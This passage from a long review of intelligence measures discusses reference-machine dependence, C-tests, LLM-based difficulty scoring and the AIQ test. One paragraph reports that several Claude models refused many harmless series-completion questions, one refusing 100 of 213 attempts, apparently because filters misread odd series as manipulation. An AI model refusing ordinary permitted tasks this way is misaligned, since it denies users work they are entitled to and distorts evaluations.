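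| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on the ordinary machine U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, m is the number of rounds that matter, π is the rule that AIXI follows, and ε is the expected reward below which it breaks the rule.

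The indifference prior looks contrived, as one would hope. If 1,000 rounds matter, the last column is 1,000 bits, and it grows with the length of the test. But with the dogmatic prior, each machine can simulate the other using few extra bits. With ε at one in a thousand, the bad machine can run everything U can with ten extra bits. To simulate the bad machine, U needs a copy of itself, the value of ε and the rule, and "do nothing" is about as short as a rule can be. Many extra bits are needed only when the dogma itself takes many bits to describe.

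To exclude a dogmatic machine, a limit on translators would therefore have to be so strict that it would probably exclude most ordinary programming languages too. Leike and Hutter object instead that such a limit compares every candidate with a reference machine that somebody has already chosen.

### Agreeing on a natural machine

All these problems would disappear if everyone agreed on one machine. In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily. But he thought that complexities measured on reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) covers the history of the question since then.

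A few hundred bits matter enormously in an exponent, even though they make little difference to the complexity of a long novel. If two machines differ by 300 bits, the invariance theorem allows weights to change by a factor of about 10^90. Leonid Levin, another founder of the field, wrote that formulas with complexity in the exponent can tolerate a difference of only tens of bits, and ideally it would be a few. Bauwens and colleagues consider a statistical test with the same kind of formula and call the necessary precision "completely unrealistic" as a standard of proof in court.

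Several people have proposed specific machines. Levin gave a construction and thought that one version of it might differ from other natural choices by no more than several tens of bits. Gregory Chaitin used a version of the programming language LISP. John Tromp used combinatory logic, a minimal language in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody else has made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's machine. They also use the size of early interpreters, programs that let a computer run a language it wasn't built for, to estimate the distance between ordinary programming languages. Those interpreters took several kilobytes, which suggests differences of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

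These figures are upper limits on how much scores could change, and the actual changes may be far smaller. Switching from one sensible language to another might lengthen most programs by similar amounts, which would leave the relative weights roughly unchanged. Experiments are needed to test this, but the robustness checks researchers have run cover only variations of one concrete machine.

Stricter formal requirements on the reference machine don't reduce the range of possible complexity measures either. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's shortest programs be at most a constant longer than any other machine's. Ray Solomonoff made the stronger requirement that the machine run any other machine's programs unchanged once a fixed string of bits is put in front of them. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both requirements allow exactly the same complexity measures. They also point out that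 some universal machines make every complexity an even number, while others make every complexity odd.

Another proposal is to use the smallest reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of internal states and symbols, and Hibbard suggests choosing the machine with the fewest states. This would exclude machines with a long, complicated environment built in. But size can be measured in other ways, such as by the length of a universal program in combinatory logic. A small machine also has no particular connection to the tasks an evaluator cares about. An environment could have a short program only because it suits the machine's few instructions, even if it isn't simple in any sense that matters to the people using the score.

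### Letting the machines decide

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most ambitious attempt to avoid a human choice of reference machine. Its opening example is a string recording a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for this string is almost certainly about a million bits long. We can then define a second machine that prints the whole string when its program is "0", and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine when the first bit is "1". This second machine is universal, and the string's complexity on it is one bit.

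Intuitively, the ordinary machine is the better choice, and Müller looks for a mathematical reason. The other machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, whereas the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate it. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, then perhaps a random process that moves from machine to machine would spend little time on them.

In his process, each step feeds the current machine a random bit as the start of its program, and the machine's response to whatever follows defines the next machine. In the example, feeding a "1" to the second machine turns it into the ordinary one. If the share of time the process spent on each machine converged to a fixed value, that share would be a natural weight for the machine. One could then average complexity over all machines instead of picking one.

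Müller proved that no machine has a stable share of the process's time, because the process has a substantial chance of moving away and never returning. There is an endless chain of universal machines in which the probability of moving to the next machine is 1/2 at the first step, then 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. The probability of following the chain forever is the product of these numbers, about 0.29. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

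The process does settle down on some restricted sets of machines, such as those where every machine must reset to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its program. But someone has to choose the set, and Müller shows that it can't be unique. If the process settles down on one set, we can relabel the outputs of all its machines in the same way, so that each string stands for a different one. The process also settles down on the new set, but gives different weights. The two-environment example above is a small case of this, where swapping two labels reversed a ranking.

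He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail, because none can determine which string should stand for which object. His theorems cover only his own method, so he has a strong argument for the general conclusion but not a proof. Allowing only simple relabelings would not solve the problem, because deciding which ones are simple requires a measure of simplicity, which the machine was supposed to provide.

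*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It assigns weights to universal machines, each of which assigns weights to hypotheses. If every universal machine is included, this gives exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine, and adding non-universal machines doesn't change the class. So averaging over machines replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an equally arbitrary choice of weights. The paper calls this a partial answer to the search for natural machines, because if some group of machines is especially good for prediction, it can't be a group that permits arbitrary weights over machines.

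### Training agents before the test

Even if the choice of machine is arbitrary, evaluators could reduce its effects by letting agents practice on sample environments first. In pure prediction, experience makes up for a bad choice. The number of errors an ideal predictor makes on a computable sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence is.

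More data may not correct for the choice of reference machine when an agent's actions affect what it sees. Leike and Hutter imagine an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the reference machine makes AIXI dogmatic about a rule that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will keep following that rule and score lower than an agent that guesses at random. AIXI learns to predict accurately what its own behavior will earn, but it learns nothing about alternatives it never tries.

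Agents that explore more can recover. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent with an added exploration component, whose average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero in every environment, whichever machine it uses. Another option is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random from those it considers plausible and acts for a while as if that environment were real. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that this agent's expected shortfall also tends to zero.

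Scoring agents on their long-run behavior would therefore remove much of the dependence on the machine, but it would ignore how an agent behaves before it has learned, which makes it a poor basis for judging whether the agent is safe to use. Such a score compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into hell, where no action earns any reward, has no shortfall. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

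Letting an agent practice on sample environments can solve part of this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two environments that are identical except that the actions leading to heaven and hell are swapped. An agent that has never seen either must guess, and a wrong guess loses it 1,000 units of reward over 1,000 rounds. If it practices on a sample in which one environment is much more common, it can learn which guess is better. That would prevent an able agent from getting a low score merely because its designers had assumed a different reference machine.

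But the samples have to come from some machine. In the two-environment example, agents A and B would practice mostly on whichever environment the machine generated more often, and the test would then give that environment the most weight. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* describes a related trade-off for predictors trained on a mix of an original task distribution and a new one. Increasing the new distribution's share strengthens the performance guarantee on it but weakens the guarantee on the original.

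### A machine that resembles the physical world

Hibbard gives up on finding a neutral reference machine. He recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in numerical operations, and wants observations and actions to be numbers too. Our best predictions of the physical world come from numerical programs, and in short programs of this kind, a slightly different action usually has a slightly different effect. An agent can then apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one, which is how people cope with a world that never repeats exactly. He would also keep his lower and upper limits on the size of environments.

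This proposal is the most attractive for an evaluator because it chooses environments that resemble the world in which people will use the system. But adopting it means accepting that the measure needs human judgment. Hibbard writes that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in the physical world. Programming language designers chose operations to suit human purposes, so the resulting weights will reflect those purposes. A language suited to physics may give falling objects short programs but need very long ones for a negotiation or a computer network, and it isn't obvious how many bits those should take.

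Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that the problem precedes the choice of reference machine. He says Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software, although software affects the world only through something that interprets it. He writes the outcome as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that runs it and f₃ is the environment that determines success. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the outcome while f₁ stays the same, so a claim about f₁ alone has no objective basis. He calls this mistake computational dualism because he thinks AI researchers have given a Turing machine the role of connecting mind and body, which Descartes gave to the pineal gland.

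Bennett would measure the software, its hardware and its surroundings as one system. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some more. He also questions whether short descriptions are the right goal. In experiments on binary arithmetic, programs that chose the rule that constrained behavior least generalized 110 to 500% better than programs that chose the shortest rule.

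His diagnosis fits the theorems well, and it supports testing a model together with its prompt and tools. But his comparison is seriously limited as a replacement for the score, because it ranks one system above another only if the first can do everything the second can. If one system can write software but not drive, and another can drive but not write software, the definition does not rank them. Most pairs of real systems are probably like this. To rank them, we would have to decide how much each task counts, which is what the choice of reference machine determines in Legg and Hutter's measure.

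### Declaring the machine

The remaining option is to pick a machine, publish it, and accept that the scores are relative to it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on because it stands out. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them to the common machine. The paper argues that the specific choice then matters little, provided the machines used in its proofs have short descriptions.

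That is a reasonable way to keep the constants in theorems small, but even a small constant can change a ranking of agents, since three bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B. Still, if evaluators declared which machine they used, two laboratories that tested the same agent would be estimating the same quantity, and critics could rerun the test on a different machine to see whether the order changed. If a ranking stayed the same across a dozen languages that different people had designed for different purposes, an evaluator would have some reason to trust it, even though a contrived machine could always reverse it.

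The evaluator would also have to show that scores on the declared machine predict performance on tasks outside the test, which no theorem about program length can establish. Bauwens and colleagues mention large language models as a possible source of weights, since their training data reflects much human experience, but people would still need to agree on which model to use.

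## Complexity and difficulty, and tests that compute difficulty in advance

Publishing the reference machine fixes K for every environment, but K is only the length of the environment's program, and an environment with a long program can still be easy to do well in. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment where the agent's actions and observations are related in many complex ways, but the reward is always the maximum. Its K is high, and an agent would have little hope of predicting what it will observe next, but it could get a perfect score by doing nothing.

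Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe three complex environments that are easy for less obvious reasons. The first runs for 1,000 rounds without any pattern and then repeats them forever. Its program has to store all 1,000 rounds, but an agent with enough memory only has to notice the repetition. The second gives the same observation and reward in every round except those whose number is a power of two, when both depend on a complicated formula over the agent's earlier actions. Only ten of the first 1,000 rounds are exceptions. In the third, the agent has two actions to choose from, and every sequence of actions leads somewhere simple except one, which leads to a complex part of the environment. If that sequence is 20 actions long, an agent acting at random has about a one in a million chance of ever seeing the complex part.

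They conclude that a high K does not guarantee difficulty, but that an environment with a low K will look simple. The second claim is doubtful, because their own footnote mentions a simple program that outputs the digits of π, which look random to anyone who doesn't recognize them. An environment that rewarded the agent for predicting the next digit would have a low K, but most agents would do badly in it.

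Legg and Hutter knew that complexity and difficulty differ, but they still weighted environments by complexity. They wanted the score to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which applies to hypotheses about how the environment works. Weighting by difficulty would instead apply the razor to plans for getting reward. A good plan doesn't require a correct hypothesis, since an agent in the environment that always gives the maximum reward can be completely wrong about how it works and still behave perfectly. Weighting by complexity is consistent with their aim, but it leaves an evaluator with no way to tell which tasks are hard.

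### Difficulty as the complexity of a solution

Legg and Hutter informally define a difficult problem as one whose simplest good solution is complex. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, proposes building tests on this idea, with a task's difficulty defined as the complexity of the simplest policy, or rule of behavior, that achieves an acceptable result. Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable, and that choice can greatly change the difficulty. For example, a policy that makes legal chess moves is much simpler than one that beats a grandmaster.

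He also considers some alternatives. The average result of a random agent gives little more than a baseline. Averaging over all policies, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, lets the few shortest policies determine the result. Dividing a policy's length by the reward it earns assumes that twice the reward should take twice as many bits, and he sees no clear reason why it should.

According to the same note, the complexity of an environment is roughly an upper limit on the complexity of an acceptable policy. This is because a policy can contain a copy of the environment's program, try every sequence of actions on the copy and pick the best. Such a policy is only slightly longer than the environment's program, but it may take an impractically long time to run. For example, a short program can contain the rules of chess and search every possible game, but no computer could finish the search.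 Perfect chess would therefore look fairly easy if difficulty were measured by program length alone.

Levin's Kt deals with this by adding running time to program length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)

Here p is any program that produces x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose a 20-bit program produces a string in about a million steps (2²⁰), and a 30-bit program produces it in 16 steps (2⁴). Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its steps gives totals of 40 for the first and 34 for the second. If no other program has a lower total, the string's Kt is 34, even though its K is at most 20.

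The logarithm comes from universal search, which Levin devised for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs in turn for increasing amounts of time, with more time for short programs than long ones. If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds it within about 2^ℓ × t steps. The logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t, so each extra bit of Kt doubles the maximum number of steps needed by a solver that starts with no information about the answer.

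Unlike K, Kt is computable. If a known program puts a string's Kt at 30 or less, then any better program must be shorter than 30 bits and must stop within 2³⁰ steps. An evaluator can run every such program and abandon those that take too long, so programs that never stop are no longer an obstacle. The search takes roughly 30 billion steps. With a bound of 60 it would take more than a billion times as long, so this method is practical only for short programs.

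Environments run forever and so have no total running time. To adapt Kt to them, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead use the time of the environment's slowest response within a set number of rounds. Environments that would take years to respond therefore get a high complexity, but this is still the complexity of the environment and not of a good policy.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already used Kt in the C-test (C for comprehension), which they published in 1998. Each question is a series of letters, and the task is to give the next one. Complexity and difficulty are the same here because the program that generates a series is also the solution, and anyone who finds it can continue the series.

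They generated the series with programs in a minimal language, and calculated the difficulty of each from the best program they could find by enumeration. The difficulty level is roughly a number of instructions. Any finite series can continue in any way, so they kept a series only if no program of about the same length produced a different continuation. Hernández-Orallo explains that this requirement excludes a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice, and the two rules are about equally simple.

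These three series passed the filter:

| Level | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The series at level 9 takes every third letter. The one at level 12 alternates between two series, one running backward through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other taking every second letter (a, c, e, g). The series at level 14 fits a pattern of growing blocks (c, a, b; d, b, c, c; e, c, d, d, d). Each new block moves the letters of the previous block forward by one and repeats the last letter one more time.

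A person's score is the sum of their shares of correct answers at each level, with levels counting equally or harder levels counting for more. Suppose Ana solves everything from level 7 to level 10 and nothing above, while Ben solves half the questions at every level from 7 to 14. With equal weights, each gets 4 points out of 8. If each level counts in proportion to its number, Ben leads by 42 to 34. If each level instead counted half as much as the one below, Ana would get 94% of the available points and Ben 50%. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes a basic difference between the C-test and Legg and Hutter's approach. The C-test can use whatever difficulties suit the person or system, while the universal distribution favors simple environments for everyone.

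People did worse on the series with higher computed difficulty, as the theory predicted, and their results correlated strongly with their results on a standard IQ test. But *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the experiment as amateur and points out that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ too. The test's creators also chose the range of levels by their own judgment, because series below 7 looked trivial to them and those above 14 looked really challenging. In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo observes that people's success rate seems very low from level 8 onward, which would make most of that range too hard for the people tested.

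Still, it was an achievement to calculate, without any data about people, an order of difficulty that people's results broadly followed.

### A small program that passed IQ tests

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported on a program that took human IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe it as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It had about 960 lines of Perl, many of them for reading questions and formatting answers, plus a list of 25,143 words. It handled only two kinds of question: filling in a missing letter or number, and finding a prefix or suffix that completes several words. On every other kind, it received the score expected from random guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some tests.

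It could also score slightly higher than people on the C-test, and it solved some of the test's high-level series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that the mathematical theory survived but the research plan took "a fatal torpedo".

This is because Kt measures the search required of a solver with no prior knowledge. The Perl program's programmers expected arithmetic progressions, squares, Fibonacci sequences and so on, and wrote code to check for each. Given a, d, g, j, such a program only needs to find the step size. A computed level of 9 or 14 therefore describes a series relative to a reference machine, and may greatly overstate the difficulty for a system whose designers knew what kind of series to expect.

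The correlation with IQ does not help here, because it holds only for people. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that IQ tests cover narrow abilities which, in people, reflect ability on a much broader set of tasks. Nothing guarantees that they do so in a machine. Completing series is closely tied to general intelligence in people, while reading distorted letters on a website probably isn't, yet the letters were harder for the machines of the time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect that if the series were replaced with questions that programs fail, the questions would have to change year after year, and would separate people from current machines without measuring the intelligence of either.

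Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the C-test is not universal, because it may cover only part of intelligence and does not suit every kind of subject. This leaves it as a test of one ability, and its difficulty values hold only for a solver without relevant knowledge.

### Using a language model as the reference machine

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a successor, C-test ONE, which builds in knowledge by using a language model as the reference machine. Its programs are prompts in ordinary English. For example, "The kings and queens of England" can be a very short program for a very long list, because the model already contains the list.

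The length of a prompt is measured in bits and depends on how well the reference model can predict it. A token (a word or piece of a word) that the model gives a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The running time is the number of tokens the model processes to reach its answer, including its reasoning. The difficulty of a question is the length of the shortest hint that gets the model to continue the series correctly, plus the logarithm of the running time. The model sees the start of the series before the hint, so the hint only has to supply what the series doesn't already show.

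One question takes its terms in turn from Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and shows 13 terms, including four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter). The next term is "umami". The reference model here was Qwen3-14B, a small open model that runs on a modest graphics card. Without a hint, it went back to "sweet" after the four tastes. It made the same mistake with the hint "basic tastes", which takes 30.8 bits. With "5 basic tastes", which takes 31.6 bits, it got all 20 of the next terms right using 1,184 tokens. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2, gives a difficulty of 41.8 bits. This is an upper limit, since an untried hint that takes fewer bits might also work.

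A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the questions. For each one, it composed a rule, ran it repeatedly to check that it always gave the same series, and looked for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continued differently. A question passed only if every rival's description was at least about 20 bits longer than the best description of the series, which is roughly the length added by an exception to a rule. The reference model, Qwen3-14B, then had to continue the series with the help of some hint. Of 151 questions, 107 gave consistent series, 71 of those had no rival within the 20-bit margin, and Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of the 71.

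A weak model can set questions for stronger ones this way because checking a rule is easier than finding it. Gemini starts from the rule and Qwen3-14B gets a hint, but the systems being tested get neither.

The umami question passed the filter, but its answer is still debatable. Many people learned that there are four basic tastes, so for them the same rule leads naturally to "sweet", which was also Qwen3-14B's answer. The official answer is "umami" because Gemini ran the rules at that stage and used five basic tastes.

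### Scores of twelve systems

Hernández-Orallo gave the questions to twelve language models. Each had three attempts at every question and had to get all of the next five terms right. The table gives each model's average score on the 71 questions without simple rivals. It also gives the difficulties at which each model is predicted to succeed two-thirds and one-third of the time. These predictions come from a curve fitted to the 51 questions with a computed difficulty.

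| System | Correct | Two-thirds success | One-third success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5* | 57% | 119 bits | 182 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54% | 113 bits | 168 bits |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | 52% | 116 bits | 165 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 5* | 47% | 104 bits | 161 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 38% | 88 bits | 131 bits |
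| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 81 bits | 123 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 59 bits | 94 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 8 bits | 11 bits |

The asterisks mark models that passed a question to another model when they refused to answer it. On its own, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged strange series as attempts to manipulate it. When it answered, it gave on average 86% of the terms correctly before its first mistake, the highest figure of any system. But the questions it answered were probably easier than average, since the questions that Anthropic's models refused at least once had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the rest. Fable's place in the table therefore depends on how often it refused and on which model answered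 in its place, as well as on its ability to find patterns.

Computed difficulty (Kt) predicted the results well. Across the 51 questions, its rank correlation with average success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. But much simpler measures came close. The number of characters in the full description with the lowest Kt reached −0.70, and Kt without running time reached −0.78. Kt had a clearer advantage on the harder questions, those above 101 bits, where its correlation with the success of the six strongest systems was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

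Hernández-Orallo's main claim is that the test can include questions beyond the abilities of the strongest systems. Its hardest question has a difficulty of 380 bits, twice the level at which GPT-5.6-sol's predicted success falls to one-third. Only ten questions are harder than that one-third level. GPT-5.6-sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, but with so few questions, its true rate of doing so could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The method can evidently produce questions that the best of these systems usually fail, but Hernández-Orallo has not yet measured how success declines above that level.

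There is also some evidence that the scores agree with results outside the test. Ten of the systems appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. For these ten, the rank correlation between the test scores and the index was 0.76. That is better evidence than the 1998 test had for machines, but almost any demanding test would probably put ten systems of such different strength in a similar order.

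### What changes with the reference model

To test how much the choice of reference machine matters, Hernández-Orallo recomputed the difficulties with two other models, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The rankings of the twelve systems hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and those measured with Phi-4-reasoning were about the same. He takes this as a sign that changing the model only changes the unit, like converting between kelvin and another temperature scale that starts at absolute zero.

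The stable rankings are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three sets of difficulties apply to the same battery of questions and the same answers. A system that solves more of the questions will tend to rank higher whichever model supplies the difficulties. A stronger check would pair each reference model with a different composer and a fresh set of questions.

The difficulties of individual questions changed much more. The umami question rose from 41.8 bits to 74.9 with Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning could not continue it with any of the hints tried. Another question had a difficulty of 97 bits with Qwen3-14B and 12 with Phi-4-reasoning, while a third had 12 with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4-reasoning. If a bit stands for a doubling of search effort, a difference of 85 bits is a factor of more than 10²⁵. On the 28 questions that both models could continue, the two models' difficulties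 predicted the other systems' success about equally well, at −0.35 and −0.33. But each model's successes fitted its own difficulties better than they fitted the other model's. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo argues that a reference model should never take a test it helped to build.

So the evaluator now makes an arbitrary choice of language model instead of abstract machine, and the theorems about bad reference machines still apply. Using a language model does help evaluators, because there are far fewer plausible language models than universal machines, and anyone can download these three and check the numbers. But the difficulties now depend on what a model learned from human writing, so the measure is no longer independent of people. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the questions are in English and dominated by Western culture, and suggests changing the composer and the reference model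 to cover other languages and cultures.

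## Trials on sampled environments: artificial agents and people

The C-test cannot show how well an agent explores, because its series of letters or words stay the same whatever the test-taker does. Legg and Hutter's score depends on environments that respond to actions, so an evaluator has to generate such environments and run agents in them to estimate it. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called their estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

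### Drawing programs at random

Weighting environments by complexity seems to require K, which no program can compute. Legg and Veness get around this by tossing a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of coming up, so programs turn up as often as their weights require, and a plain average does the rest:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Here N is the number of programs drawn, and V(π, pᵢ) is the reward agent π earned in a single trial of the i-th program.

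The result differs slightly from Legg and Hutter's score because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest. Sampling programs is faster than computing each environment's complexity. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs, while the AIQ test runs only the programs it draws. However, the evaluator never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of one program for it.

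Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discard any that needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round. They also drop the rule that total reward can't exceed 1, because there is no general way to tell whether a program meets it. Instead, each reward lies between −100 and 100, and every trial has a fixed number of rounds. They decided against discounting later rewards because that would give the least weight to the rounds in which the agent has learned the most.

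### A machine with eight symbols

Legg and Veness use BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. A BF program works on a row of cells that each hold a number. Two symbols move left or right along the row, two raise or lower the current number by one, two read input and write output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. They added a symbol that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. The symbol # ends a program.

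In each round, the program receives the agent's latest action and a history of earlier ones. The first number it writes is the reward and the next is the observation. In the standard version, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and wrap around. One very short program is `,+.#`, which reads the action, adds one and writes the result as the reward. If the five numbers correspond to rewards spaced evenly from −100 to 100, action 3 becomes 4 and earns 100, while action 4 wraps around to 0 and earns −100, so the agent only has to discover that action 3 is best.

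An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign. With the signs reversed, the best action in this example is 4. An agent that acts at random behaves the same way in both versions, so its expected rewards cancel out and its expected AIQ is zero.

### Reducing the effect of luck

Halving the error in an average over randomly drawn programs takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness therefore use stratified sampling, which groups programs by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain. The test runs more programs from groups where an agent's rewards vary a lot, then weights each group's average by the group's true share of random draws. For one agent, this cut the proportion of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%, and raised the proportion with 20 to 40 symbols. Stratified sampling made the test roughly four times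 as efficient.

The test also runs each program twice, with normal and with reversed rewards, so that a program that is generous to everyone cancels out. For agents that learn, this typically improved efficiency by less than 1.5 times. To compare two agents, Legg and Veness give both the same programs, which makes it less likely that one wins because it got an easier sample. The variance of the difference between agents A and B is

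Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose each estimate has a variance of 1. If separate samples make the covariance zero, the difference between the estimates has a variance of 2. If shared programs raise the covariance to 0.8, the variance of the difference falls to 0.4.

### Scores of learning algorithms

Legg and Veness tested a random agent and five that learn. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates how much immediate and later reward will follow each action in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) is more general, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

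Each test used 10,000 samples, except for MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as expected, in ascending order: the random agent, which scored zero, then Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Shorter trials lowered every score. They also changed MC-AIXI's rank, because its complex model learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves the timing of rewards to each environment, but here the evaluator sets one trial length for all environments, and that choice can determine which agent scores highest.

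Legg and Veness repeated the test with 2, 10 and 20 numbers instead of 5. They also enlarged the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computation. The results were qualitatively the same, although agents learned more slowly when they had more actions or observations.

These checks cover only variants of one machine. All of them use the same BF instructions, so `,+.#` is always among the shortest programs, and an environment that needs several nested loops always takes a longer program. Legg and Veness point out that a language like Lisp would favor environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favor those built from logical rules. An agent suited to lists could then rank higher under Lisp. Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point, but find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

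### Repeating the test

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), Ondřej Vadinský reports repeating these experiments with fresh samples of programs. Freq and the Q-learners scored within 1.4 points of the original results at every trial length, and the agents ranked in the same order by best score. MC-AIXI differed more, scoring 3.5 points higher than before in trials of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in trials of 100,000, but Legg and Veness's settings for it were unknown.

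MC-AIXI's score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings and grouped them by their values. In the longest trials, the average score was about 27 in the worst group and 52 in the best. An evaluator who tried only one combination could therefore score MC-AIXI at about half of what it can achieve.

Vadinský could not reproduce one of the robustness checks. As the number of possible actions grew, every agent except Freq scored lower, MC-AIXI's score fell most, and the ranking changed. This may have happened because he had tuned the agents for the version with five numbers. He concludes in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. It was already known from theorems that rankings can reverse on contrived machines, but this ranking changed between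 close variants of a simple machine that was not contrived.

### What the sampled programs do

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had objected that trivial environments would receive nearly all the weight. Legg and Veness found that BF programs of 20 symbols or more still had a significant share, which suggests otherwise. But a long random program can do very little. In *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* (2018), Vadinský searched 200,000 sampled programs for symbol patterns that reveal what a program does, and found that about 74% contained code whose effect a later instruction overwrites.

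In about 17% of the programs the reward was always random, so no agent could do better than any other. In another 34% the reward depended trivially on the agent's action, as in `,+.#`. At most about half contained a process that a certain action sets off, and Vadinský expects complex behavior to matter in these programs. These figures are estimates because different programs can produce the same behavior.

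He then changed the sampler to remove some of the pointless code and most of the programs with random rewards. The share of random-reward programs fell to 4%, but the share of programs with trivial rewards rose to 41%. Removing the random-reward programs raised the agents' average score in the longest trials by 8.7 points, roughly what one would expect if those programs contributed nothing on average. If an agent scores 50 while 17% of programs give it an expected reward of zero, cutting that share to 4% raises its score to about 58. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, even though the language and the agents are the same.

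In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two newer methods that train neural networks, including Proximal Policy Optimisation, which developers have also widely used to train language models. With enough training, their highest scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, a method from 1989. With little training, the scores differed greatly. Vadinský and Zeman see these results as evidence that the test is useful, but the results also fit Vadinský's earlier suspicion that the environments may not be complex enough to bring out large differences between agents.

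### Environments with Good and Evil

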